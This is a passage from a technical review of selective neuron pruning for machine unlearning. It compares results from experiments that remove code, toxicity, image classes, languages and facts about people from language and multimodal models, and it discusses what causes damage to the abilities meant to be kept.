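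For single attention neurons, it made almost no difference whether Pochinkov and Schoots scored them before or after the model applied the attention weights. They also tested whether the neurons were simply the wrong units. With no σ between the value matrix W_v and the output matrix W_o, one can rotate a head's neurons without changing what the head computes. They used singular value decomposition, which factors the product of the two matrices as

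W_o · W_v = U · S · Vᵀ

where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and S is diagonal. They then set the new value matrix to √S · Vᵀ and the new output matrix to U · √S, adjusting the biases to match. The model's behaviour hardly changed, as it should: OPT-1.3B's accuracy on code went from 70.457% to 70.456%. But the new neurons were no easier to prune selectively, and possibly slightly harder.

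This result is evidence against only the rotation given by singular value decomposition. That method finds the directions that a head transmits most strongly, without using information about which text is code. A rotation fitted to the forget and retain sets might separate the two better.

### Dropout as an explanation

Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that feed-forward neurons are more specialised in OPT and Galactica because their developers trained the feed-forward layers with dropout. This surprised them because they had expected dropout to create redundancy, which would make abilities harder to separate.

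OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa all had a dropout rate of 0.1, while Pythia had none. Some other differences don't set Pythia apart, since only OPT uses ReLU instead of GELU, only Galactica has no biases, and only RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token. But Pythia has two other unique features. EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, which was also the retain set, and each of its layers runs the attention and feed-forward parts in parallel instead of one after the other. Because Pythia is the only family without dropout, the comparison can't separate the effect of dropout from the effects of these two features.

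How well the dropout explanation fits also depends on the measure. It fits the top-10 figures well, because attention neurons score about the same in all three models while feed-forward neurons score far lower in Pythia. On the top-1 figures, Pythia's feed-forward neurons score 13.4 points lower than OPT's, but its attention neurons score 18.2 points higher, which dropout in the feed-forward layers doesn't explain.

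Pochinkov and Schoots cite Pona's earlier finding that dropout suppresses superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses this term for when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which makes neurons polysemantic. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) provides further evidence from networks with 16 to 128 hidden units, trained on three simple logic tasks. Raising the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9 steadily reduced the effective number of features, by up to half.

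However, fewer features do not necessarily mean more specialised neurons. The same paper cites Marshall and Kirchner's finding that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because a feature has to be spread over several neurons to remain available when some are switched off. It suggests that both findings can be true because each feature takes up more neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) also describes this redundancy as making neurons with a single meaning less likely.

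Redundancy alone wouldn't prevent selective pruning. If five neurons all respond only to code, they all get high scores and pruning can delete them together. Selective pruning is harder when neurons that respond to code also support other abilities, and the evidence on superposition doesn't show how often that happens in a large language model. Dropout could also widen the gap without any specialisation, because a model trained to work with missing units may lose general accuracy more slowly as pruning proceeds.

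Ordinary dropout chooses units at random, regardless of the input, so it puts no obvious pressure on neurons to specialise by subject. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tried a version that applies this pressure by keeping some neurons always active in training and activating the rest only for particular images. They trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong, so the network could fit the wrong labels only by memorising them.

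On CIFAR-10, switching off the image-specific neurons after training cut accuracy on the mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. A network with ordinary dropout memorised 99.5% of the wrong labels. Training can therefore assign material to removable neurons, but this experiment relied on fixing in advance which neurons each image could use.

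Pruning two language models that differ only in their dropout rate would test the dropout explanation directly. Pochinkov and Schoots proposed a related experiment, adding dropout to attention neurons to see whether they become more specialised, but did not run it.

### Where facts and memorised examples lie

Most evidence about depth comes from studies of facts and memorised examples rather than broad skills. Dai and colleagues used attribution to find knowledge neurons and reported that most were in the top few of BERT's 12 layers. For the capital of Ireland, for example, they found two neurons, in layers 9 and 10. They applied a single cut-off across the whole network for each prompt, so a layer whose neurons strongly affect the answer could contribute many neurons and another layer none.

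This doesn't show that the top layers store the facts, because a neuron near the output can affect the answer directly, whereas later layers can offset or transform the contribution of a neuron lower down. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers of language models tended to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers included neurons dedicated to high-level features. If so, the middle layers should be easier to prune selectively than the early ones.

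Maini and colleagues tested the common belief that memorisation in image classifiers happens in the last few layers. In trained networks, they returned one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. Doing this to the final layers hardly affected accuracy on the mislabelled images, and the layers that did matter differed between architectures. They also reset single layers and retrained them only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the memorised wrong labels, so the rest of the network must already have contained the necessary information.

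Single neurons gave a clearer result than layers. In a small residual network, Maini and colleagues zeroed the most important channels for an image until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The important channels were spread over several layers, in a similar distribution for both kinds of image.

These results are evidence against choosing one layer in advance and pruning only there. They also suggest that pruning may work less well for removing skills than for removing memorised examples. Changing the network's predictions for ordinary images, which rely on features shared with other images, required deleting three times as many channels as for memorised images, and reduced accuracy on the rest of the training set more.

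### One ranking or a fixed share per layer

Pruning several layers requires deciding how to divide the deletions among them. One option is to rank all the neurons in the network together and delete the top 2%. Another is to delete the top 2% of each layer. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers with 8,192 feed-forward neurons each, both options delete about 3,900 neurons, but the second takes about 164 from every layer.

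If most code neurons lie in four of a model's 24 layers, pruning the same share of every layer puts five-sixths of the deletions in the other layers. Ranking the neurons of all layers together can concentrate deletions in those four, but it can also remove so much of one layer that the model stops working. It also requires scores that are comparable between layers, which depends on the scale of their activations.

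Consider two neurons that are both eight times as active on code as on general text. One is in a layer with small activations and the other in a layer where everything is ten times larger:

| | Forget | Retain | Difference | Ratio, ε = 0 | Ratio, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale layer | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Large-scale layer | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 8 | 6.7 |

When neurons from all layers are ranked together, a difference score strongly favours layers with large activations. A pure ratio gives the same score to two neurons that differ only in activation scale, but adding the constant ε brings back some of the bias. Pruning a fixed share of each layer solves the problem for the difference score, because multiplying every score in a layer by the same factor doesn't change their order.

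It doesn't fully solve the problem for a ratio with a fixed ε, because the retain set has little effect on the ranking in a layer whose retain importances are far below ε. Setting ε in proportion to each layer's average activation would avoid this.

Forget-It-All uses fixed shares within each layer. It keeps as candidates the weights that rank highest both across the layer and among the inputs to their own output channel. Deng and colleagues compared this double requirement with each ranking alone. The classifier still recognised 1.9% of the objects with both requirements, 2.4% with the channel ranking alone and 2.8% with the layer ranking alone. This is odd because, at the same percentages, the double requirement can't select more weights than either ranking alone, so it should remove less. All three versions fix the share within each layer, so the comparison doesn't test a single ranking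 over the whole network.

### Retraining selected layers

Two other methods from 2026 choose layers for unlearning but retrain them instead of pruning. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, score each layer by

‖gradient of the forget loss‖ / (‖gradient of the retain loss‖ + ε)

The layer score resembles the ratio score for neurons, but it measures how sensitive the forget and retain losses are to the layer's weights. FOM-UL trains the highest-scoring layers so that the model performs badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. If too much of the forget-set information remains in the model, FOM-UL trains another layer.

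The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Both measures range from 0 to 10 and are based on the overlap between the model's text and the reference text.

| Layers retrained | Forget material reproduced | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| One late layer | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Four middle to late layers | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Eight, mostly middle to late | 1.30 | 2.90 |
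| Twelve, at all depths | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| Four early layers | 4.80 | 2.05 |

Retraining early layers was worse on both measures. This supports preferring later layers more than it supports the score, since the table has no comparison with four randomly chosen middle or late layers. That comparison matters because Chen and colleagues found that random choices often did nearly as well as located ones in the tests of whole matrices described earlier.

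In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer suits every input. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and another, the oracle, on everything except the forget set. As the oracle processed a question from the forget set, they replaced its residual stream at one layer with the first model's. The oracle's accuracy on the forget-set answers rose from 61% to 100%.

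It matters how early the replacement starts to produce that rise. Near the last layer, the first model has almost finished computing its answer, so a rise that appeared only there would be unremarkable. Kim and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the replacement succeeded and continued to succeed at every later layer, and this boundary varied widely between inputs. They conclude that layers up to the boundary form the answer, while the layers above only read it out, which the model also needs to do for other questions.

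To estimate the boundary without an oracle, TULIP applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at each layer (the logit lens) and finds the layer from which the correct token stays ranked first. It then fine-tunes the model to remove the answer's direction from the residual stream at that layer. The best single layer for all inputs was near the second-to-last, but choosing a layer for each input worked better. Choosing layers the same way in four existing fine-tuning methods also made the models resemble the oracle more closely on forgotten material, though Kim and colleagues ran each combination only once.

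TULIP measures success at the chosen layer, but training can change every layer up to that point, so the strong result for a late fixed layer doesn't mean that editing late layers alone is enough. FOM-UL, by contrast, changes only the layers it selects.

Selective pruning can't adopt TULIP's choice directly, because a deleted neuron is missing for every input. Ranking neurons across many layers at least allows deletions at the different depths where answers form. If Kim and colleagues are right about readout, deleting neurons near the output risks damaging layers that other answers also pass through, even if those neurons have the highest attribution scores.

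## Experiments on removing code, toxicity, image classes and languages

The most thorough test of selective pruning is still the original one, in which Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove the ability to predict computer code. They used GitHub code as the forget set and the filtered Pile as the retain set, and pruned feed-forward neurons in OPT, Galactica and Pythia models with up to about seven billion parameters, and in the smaller RoBERTa. Other researchers have since used related scores to remove languages and facts about people, with less consistent results.

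### Code and Python

When OPT-6.7B's accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, its accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. By the time the drop on general text reached 20%, the drop on code was about 80%. These drops are relative to the model's original accuracy. If a model started with OPT-1.3B's accuracy of 70% on code and 51% on the Pile, the milder edit would leave it with 46% on code and 49% on the Pile, and the stronger one with 14% and 41%.

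As pruning went on, the same amount of forgetting came with more damage. Over the first 5% of damage, there was seven times as much forgetting as damage, but over the next 15% there was only three times as much, as expected if pruning removes the most specialised neurons first.

The perplexity results are similar. In the same model, perplexity rose 64-fold on code and doubled on general text. The rise on code was six times as large on a logarithmic scale, since 64 is 2⁶. But a doubling means that the model typically gives each correct token half its former probability, which is a large loss on text that the edit was supposed to leave unaffected.

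Code was harder to separate from general text in smaller models and in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots compare their results with those of an earlier method that deleted medical data from a classifier and lowered its accuracy by 3% on the deleted data and 1.5% on the rest. The two results are hardly comparable, because deleting particular records doesn't necessarily remove an ability.

Python was harder to separate from code in general than code was from the Pile. The GitHub collection used as the retain set includes Python, so a successful edit was bound to lower accuracy on the retain set too. Programming languages also share features such as arithmetic, brackets and English variable names, and neurons that handle these would not score high for Python.

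These figures don't measure whether the pruned model can write a working program. Many tokens in a program are free choices, such as the name of a variable, so a model can mispredict them and still write correct code. But one wrong token can stop a program from running, so a model might become useless for programming long before its accuracy reaches 14%. Part of the score also depends on predicting text in GitHub files that isn't code, such as licence notices, since "License" is among the 50 most common tokens in the Python data.

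Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether their pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted like code. In the experiment described earlier, Li, Sun and Weng tested the programs that models wrote, but selective pruning broke the model.

### Birds, rockets and mushrooms

Bird recognition was easy to separate from other image recognition. Pochinkov and Schoots used vision transformers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The forget set contained images from 56 bird classes, from ostrich to albatross, and the retain set contained images from the remaining classes. The separation was probably easy partly because the two sets share no correct labels, whereas code and ordinary prose share many words and numbers. Telling one bird from another may also depend on features that help identify few other classes.

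They then compared selective pruning with other unlearning methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, removing either rockets or mushrooms. The reference is a model retrained from scratch without the removed class. Fine-tuning continues training for five passes through the images of the other classes. The incompetent-teacher method trains the model to imitate a useless model on the unwanted images. The comparison also includes two other established methods, UNSIR and amnesiac unlearning.

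The attack score is the percentage of forget images that a membership inference attack identifies as training data. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Other classes (rocket removed) | Rocket | Attack | Other classes (mushroom removed) | Mushroom | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.8 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 89.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Retraining | 90.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
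| Fine-tuning | 85.5 | 60.1 | 1.2 | 85.3 | 70.8 | 0.8 |
| Incompetent teacher | 87.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| UNSIR | 84.0 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 83.7 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Amnesiac | 86.4 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 86.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 88.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Selective pruning | 89.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 89.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Selective pruning preserved the other classes better than every method except retraining, though the model could still recognize mushrooms slightly. It beat Selective Synaptic Dampening by only 0.5 and 0.9 points on two classes, with no error margins reported.

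The attack score should be close to the retrained model's rather than as low as possible, because a much lower score can mean that the unwanted images now get unusually strange predictions. On rockets, selective pruning came closest of all the methods, scoring 3.8 against the retrained model's 3.2. On mushrooms, it scored 2.8 against the retrained model's 0.7, and every other method except UNSIR came closer.

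Zero accuracy is also weak evidence of removal in a classifier, as the test by Muizz and colleagues with a zeroed final score showed.

Removing many image concepts at once raises another problem because some neurons are used for nearly all of them. In the text-to-image experiments described earlier, Deng and colleagues found that leaving a small share of these general-purpose neurons unpruned markedly improved image quality without undoing the forgetting.

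### Toxic comments

For toxicity, Pochinkov and Schoots used Civil Comments, a dataset of reader comments with toxicity ratings. They used comments rated 0.8 or higher as examples of the behaviour to remove, and comments rated 0.2 or lower as examples of the behaviour to keep. These two sets are much closer in style and subject than code and the Pile, so the contrast should depend less on format.

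Each model generated 1,000 continuations of a prompt, which an automatic classifier scored for toxicity. Perplexity is measured on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuning result comes from Ilharco and colleagues, who trained a copy of the model on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

| Model and edit | Toxic continuations | Mean toxicity | Perplexity |
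|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, 6.5% of attention neurons deleted | 3.5% → 0.3% | 0.08 → 0.02 | 18.0 → 18.5 |
| GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning | 4.8% → 0.8% | 0.06 → 0.01 | 16.4 → 16.9 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.5% of attention neurons deleted | 1.5% → 0.1% | 0.03 → 0.01 | 16.7 → 17.7 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, 0.5% of attention and 0.5% of feed-forward neurons deleted | 1.5% → 0.0% | 0.06 → 0.03 | 7.90 → 7.94 |

LLaMA 2's MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points. In GPT-2 Large, pruning looks slightly better than fine-tuning, but the comparison is inconclusive. Pochinkov and Schoots did not reproduce the starting values that Ilharco and colleagues had reported for the same model, so the two results rest on different measurements. The final counts are also small, and chance could easily produce the difference between three toxic continuations and eight. A count of zero in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about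 0.3%.

The test was also narrow, because GPT-2 Large continued only one prompt, "I don't care if this is controversial". LLaMA 2 rarely wrote anything toxic after that prompt, so Pochinkov and Schoots gave it "I swear, I just don't know if" instead. Low toxicity after one mild opening doesn't show how the model would respond to a direct request for abuse or to a conversation that was already toxic. It also doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to write toxic text or has only become less likely to.

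A low rate of toxic text, as measured by a classifier, can also mean that the model no longer writes coherently. After a second pruning step, LLaMA 2 produced garbled text, and the share of toxic continuations stayed at zero, although mean toxicity rose. In OPT-1.3B, mean toxicity could also rise again under much heavier pruning while the share of toxic continuations stayed low. That share is therefore informative only alongside a measure of coherence.

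### Human languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, applied the same idea to languages, with the aim of understanding multilingual models. For each feed-forward neuron, they measured p_k, the share of tokens in language k at which its activation is above zero. This is the frequency function I_freq described earlier, calculated once per language. They divided these shares by their sum to get q_1, …, q_L, which add up to one, and computed the entropy

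LAPE = −(q_1·log q_1 + q_2·log q_2 + … + q_L·log q_L)

The language activation probability entropy (LAPE) score is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. The researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out those that were rarely active in any language. They counted a neuron as specific to each language in which its activation frequency exceeded a threshold (0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B).

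A neuron can have a low entropy score even if it is not specific to one language. With natural logarithms, a neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of six other languages scores 1.23, out of a maximum of 1.95 for seven languages. A neuron active on 60% of both French and Spanish tokens, and 5% in each of the other five languages, scores almost as low, at 1.31. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) makes the same criticism of the score. In LLaMA-2, about a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese were the same.

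Tang and colleagues sampled 100 million tokens per language from Wikipedia, a thousand times as many as Pochinkov and Schoots used, and set the selected neurons' activations to zero. In LLaMA-2, BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2, perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had switched off. Selecting neurons by mean activation instead of frequency harmed other languages more. In the code experiments, however, mean absolute activation was the most reliable choice, which suggests that the best importance function depends on the task.

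The edits involved very few neurons. LLaMA-2 70B has about 2.29 million feed-forward neurons, and each language other than English had about 5,000 to 6,200 specific to it, or less than 0.3% of the total. English had only 836. Most of these language-specific neurons were in the lowest and highest layers.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate LLaMA-2 70B's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column of the table shows the other language whose score fell most.

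| Neurons switched off | Score in that language | Hardest-hit other language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 → 2.46 | French, 4.19 → 3.56 |
| French | 4.19 → 2.50 | Spanish, 3.51 → 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 → 2.01 | French, 4.19 → 2.57 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 → 2.74 | Spanish, 3.51 → 2.49 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 → 2.84 | French, 4.19 → 3.10 |
| Japanese | 2.86 → 1.84 | Chinese, 4.30 → 3.21 |

These answers show much more damage to other languages than perplexity does. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish score slightly more than the Vietnamese one, and switching off the Japanese neurons lowered the Chinese score more than the Japanese one. Switching off random neurons changed no score by more than 0.26, so general fragility doesn't explain the losses. French and Spanish are closely related, so some spillover between them is plausible, but Vietnamese and Spanish are not closely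 related. Pruning can therefore leave next-token prediction in other languages mostly intact and still damage the model's ability to write whole answers in them.

Removing a language's neurons may reduce a model's fluency in that language more than the knowledge it expressed in it. Without its neurons for Simplified Chinese, LLaMA-2 70B was asked about climbing Mount Everest. Its answer mixed Traditional Chinese characters and English, but the content still fitted the question. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports similar behaviour in Aya Expanse-8B after 1,000 neurons that help convert its internal representations into the output language were deactivated. The model became repetitive, but it sometimes gave a suitable answer in another language, such as Chinese in reply to a Japanese question.

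Most of the follow-up work has reused the score without trying to remove a language permanently. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses it to select between 1% and 5% of neurons, and *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) strengthens the neurons instead of silencing them. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the score to programming languages in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

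### People in multimodal models

The closest descendant of selective pruning is MANU, which Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, designed for models that take both images and text. Such a model may stop identifying a person in a photograph but still answer written questions about them. MANU therefore looks for neurons that respond differently to the two kinds of input. One of its four importance functions is

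I_abs = |Z_image − Z_text| / (Z_image + Z_text + ε)

where Z_image is a neuron's mean absolute activation on questions with a picture and Z_text its mean on questions without one. The other functions compare how often the neuron is active, how much its activation varies and how large its squared activations are. MANU adds up the four values, divides the total for the forget set by the total for the retain set, and zeroes the weights of the highest-scoring neurons.

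MANU's score has a weakness that the original method does not have. A neuron with an activation of 5 on every question about the people to forget, with or without a picture, and zero on everything else would be an ideal target for pruning. But if the forget set has equal numbers of questions with and without pictures, all four of the neuron's importance values on that set are zero, so MANU would not prune it.

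Liu and colleagues reported selective forgetting on MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of profiles of invented people that the models first learn through fine-tuning. When 10% of the profiles were to be forgotten, deleting 2% of neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B cut multiple-choice accuracy on those profiles from 49.2% to 38.4%, while accuracy on the remaining profiles fell from 46.7% to 44.9%. In Idefics2-8B, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5% on the profiles to forget and from 47.5% to 44.0% on the rest. Deleting 10% of LLaVA's neurons instead of 2% lowered accuracy on the profiles to forget by only another 3.6 points, but lowered accuracy on the rest by 10.7 points.

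Independent tests have mostly failed to reproduce this selectivity. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran MANU as a baseline for their own method. Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *PPU-Bench*, tested it on newer models and real public figures, whom the models knew from their original training. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy averaged over questions with and without pictures. The forget set contains 5% of the people for the first three rows and 30% for the last two.

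| Tested by | Model | People to forget | People to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.7% → 41.3% | 46.1% → 43.4% |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.6% → 52.4% | 52.1% → 52.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44.4% → 33.4% | 42.5% → 34.6% |
| Guang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.2% → 58.2% | 62.2% → 59.9% |
| Guang and colleagues | Gemma3-12B | 62.6% → 60.7% | 63.9% → 62.3% |

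The second row raises the most doubt about MANU because it uses the same model and benchmark as the first. The settings may have differed, and researchers have little incentive to tune a rival's method carefully. But the results on real people also raise doubt, because the model's performance drops about as much on people it should remember as on people it should forget.

Guang and colleagues also tried to remove only the sensitive facts about each person while keeping the rest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on the sensitive facts stayed at 65.3% with a picture and rose from 60.2% to 60.4% without one. When they instead tried to remove the facts that each person would probably want deleted, accuracy on those facts fell by six points with pictures and did not fall without them. The score on MMBench, a benchmark of general ability, fell from 90.1% to 75.1%.

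*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison of ten methods on MLLMU-Bench, tuning each under the same protocol. MANU had the lowest score for forgetting, 0.684, slightly below the 0.687 of the model before any unlearning. It preserved general performance, apparently because it changed the model so little.

But this measure is also questionable. A model that had never seen the profiles scored only 0.696, so learning them had hardly affected the score. The method with the highest forgetting score, 0.781, went far beyond that reference, which is not obviously a success.

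### Copyright, invented authors and hazardous knowledge

There is little evidence from the standard unlearning benchmarks for text. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) includes LLM-Eraser, a method based on selective pruning, as a baseline on MUSE-News, which tests the removal of copyrighted news articles. LLM-Eraser averaged 0.670 over six criteria, ahead of five other baselines (0.561 to 0.659) and behind one, RapidUn (0.697). However, the average combines forgetting with retained ability, and a ranking of complete methods doesn't show how much the choice of neurons contributed.

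Liu and colleagues say that MANU has not been tested on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, or on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Since then, no one seems to have published a test of plain activation-contrast neuron pruning on either benchmark.

The closest work on material like TOFU's uses attribution. On LUME, a benchmark whose forget and retain examples are very similar, Agarwal and colleagues found 1,768 units in OLMo-1B that mattered only to the forget set and classed 14,968 as important to both sets. If neurons overlap to a similar degree, deleting only those specific to the forget set may leave some of the targeted knowledge in place, and deleting the shared ones as well may damage knowledge the model should keep.

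On WMDP, researchers have applied the same contrast to sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Farrell and colleagues chose features that are often active on hazardous biology texts and rarely on harmless ones. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes and modifies their method. The method in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) forces the selected features to a negative value only if a passage activates enough of them. Because this rule leaves the model unchanged on other text, its results don't show what permanently deleting neurons would do.

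The code and toxicity experiments also used only models from 2023 or earlier. The newest models in the pruning tests above are Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-12B, and those tests tried to remove facts about people. No one appears to have tried to prune programming, or any hazardous skill, from a current frontier model, so it is unknown whether the separation seen in OPT-6.7B would hold in a model that programs well.

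## Damage to the abilities that should be kept

Deleting a neuron can harm a retained ability because that ability also uses the neuron, or because the whole model depends on it. The harm ranges from a drop of a fraction of a percentage point to a model that writes gibberish, and the number of deleted neurons predicts the severity poorly.

### Coding and mathematics

Li and colleagues used selective pruning as a baseline for their own methods, including Neuron Adjust, on Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They used short Python exercises to represent coding and school word problems to represent mathematics. In each experiment, one set was the forget set and the other the retain set, and they then tested the pruned models on writing programs and solving problems.

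Selective pruning removed mathematics and kept coding, but when Li and colleagues tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the output was nonsense after they pruned only 0.01% of the neurons. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 46 of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons.

The researchers think this damage probably occurs because coding and mathematics share neurons. As evidence, they point to the two Gemma-2B neurons mentioned earlier, one in the first layer and one in the last, which respond to both programming keywords and numbers. To find out what the neurons respond to, they recorded every token the model processed in both datasets, along with the input to each neuron's activation function, and had GPT-4 sort the tokens into categories.

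Such neurons clearly exist, but they don't explain this failure well. A neuron that is equally active on code and mathematics has a ratio score of about 1, so it ranks far below the top 0.01%. The first 46 neurons removed are those whose activity differs most between the two skills. Removing shared neurons would also damage code when mathematics is the target, so sharing doesn't explain why removing mathematics should succeed. The explanation could still hold if some neurons are very active on code and only weakly active on mathematics, yet essential to mathematics.

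### Possible reasons for the failure

Other experiments removed far more neurons with moderate damage. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 0.5% of LLaMA 2's feed-forward neurons (about 1,760) in their toxicity experiment, and the MMLU score barely changed. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) pruned an average of 3.4% of Mistral 7B's feed-forward neurons (about 15,600) without a general collapse in performance. Li and colleagues did not test why their result was so different, so the following explanations are conjecture.

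The narrow retain set seems unlikely to explain the damage. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman used the Pile as their retain set, whereas Li and colleagues used only mathematics problems, which left neurons needed for other text unprotected. But when Li and colleagues removed mathematics instead, they retained only Python exercises, and the pruning worked. Python exercises contain less ordinary English than word problems do, so a narrow retain set would be more likely to cause trouble in that case.

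**Gated layers.** All four models have gated feed-forward layers, unlike the models in Pochinkov and Schoots's main code experiments. But Mistral 7B and LLaMA 2 are gated too, so gating alone can't be the cause. It might contribute, because a gated activation is the product of two numbers, which makes it easier for a few neurons to have extremely large activations. If both numbers are 30, the activation is about 900, compared with 30 in a ReLU layer.

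**Generated answers.** Next-token accuracy can understate damage because the model receives the correct preceding text at every position. When the model writes an answer, each mistake becomes part of the text it reads next. If pruning caused an error at 2% of tokens, a 200-token answer would have less than a 2% chance of containing no errors. Accumulated errors could turn mild damage into many wrong answers, but they are unlikely to explain nonsense after so few deletions.

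The 46 neurons may have included one or two that the model cannot work without. This explanation fits the facts best because it would explain why the output was nonsense and not just bad mathematics. It would also explain why pruning failed in only one direction, since a neuron that is more active on code scores high when code is the forget set and low when it is the retain set.

### What pruning one subject does to others

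The Mistral experiment shows the overlap between skills in more detail. Pochinkov and colleagues pruned neurons for one kind of text at a time until next-token accuracy on that text had fallen by about 20%, then tested the model on the other kinds of text and on the MMLU subjects. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of the unpruned model's accuracy.

| Text pruned | Accuracy on it | Accuracy elsewhere |
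|---|---|---|
| Code | 78 | Stack Exchange posts 86, formal logic 80, elementary mathematics 94 |
| Stack Exchange posts | 77 | Code 76, high-school computer science 82, elementary mathematics 86 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 79 | Professional medicine 65, college biology 70, high-school European history 100 |
| PhilPapers (philosophy papers) | 78 | Philosophy 77, European Parliament proceedings 44 |

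Most of the damage was to related subjects. Removing code left mathematics fairly intact, which makes it less likely that the two skills are inseparable. However, mathematics was tested with multiple-choice questions, which are easier than working through a problem. The edit was also mild, and in a vision transformer, pruning became much less selective when the researchers aimed for a drop of 80% instead of 50%.

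The overlap was asymmetrical. Pruning to unlearn Stack Exchange hurt performance on code slightly more than on Stack Exchange, while pruning to unlearn code left Stack Exchange performance at 86%. This makes sense if code is only part of what Stack Exchange posts contain.

A small drop in next-token accuracy can be misleading. After pruning for medical papers, the model still predicted 79% as many tokens correctly in such papers, but its professional medicine exam score fell to 65% of its original value. Some other changes in exam scores are probably noise. The abstract algebra score rose to 118% of its original value after pruning for code, but that test has only 100 questions. The reported percentages all fit a baseline of 28 correct answers, so the rise would be five questions.

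The damage to European Parliament text is harder to explain. It was far greater than when pruning targeted that text directly, which left 78%. The proceedings are in many languages, so one guess is that the philosophy ranking included neurons for languages other than English.

Pochinkov and colleagues also compared the lists of selected neurons. Texts on similar subjects often shared neurons, but many of the same overlaps appeared in a copy of the model with random weights. A random network has no skills, so some of the overlap must come from similar words in the texts. Training reduced most of the extreme overlaps but kept or increased those between similar texts, such as two collections of medical papers. Overlap between two lists is therefore only weak evidence that two skills depend on the same neurons, and deleting the neurons is a better test.

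### The collapse of LLaMA 2

The clearest case of damage unrelated to any subject occurred in the toxicity experiment, where the second pruning step reduced LLaMA 2 7B's MMLU score to 0% and raised its perplexity above 100,000.

Both figures are worse than random guessing would produce. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a score of zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. LLaMA 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a perplexity of 32,000. The pruned model's perplexity was even higher because it gave high probability to wrong tokens.

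Pochinkov and Schoots suspect the cause was the loss of feed-forward neurons with very large activations, which interact with layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each part of a layer. In LLaMA models, this step divides every entry of the residual stream by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies each by a learned constant.

One huge entry can therefore control the size of all the others. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. The root mean square is about 15.7, so the ordinary entries shrink to 0.06. If pruning removes the neuron that produced the huge entry, the root mean square falls to about 1 and the ordinary entries reach the next layer almost 16 times larger than before, a size the later weights were not trained to handle.

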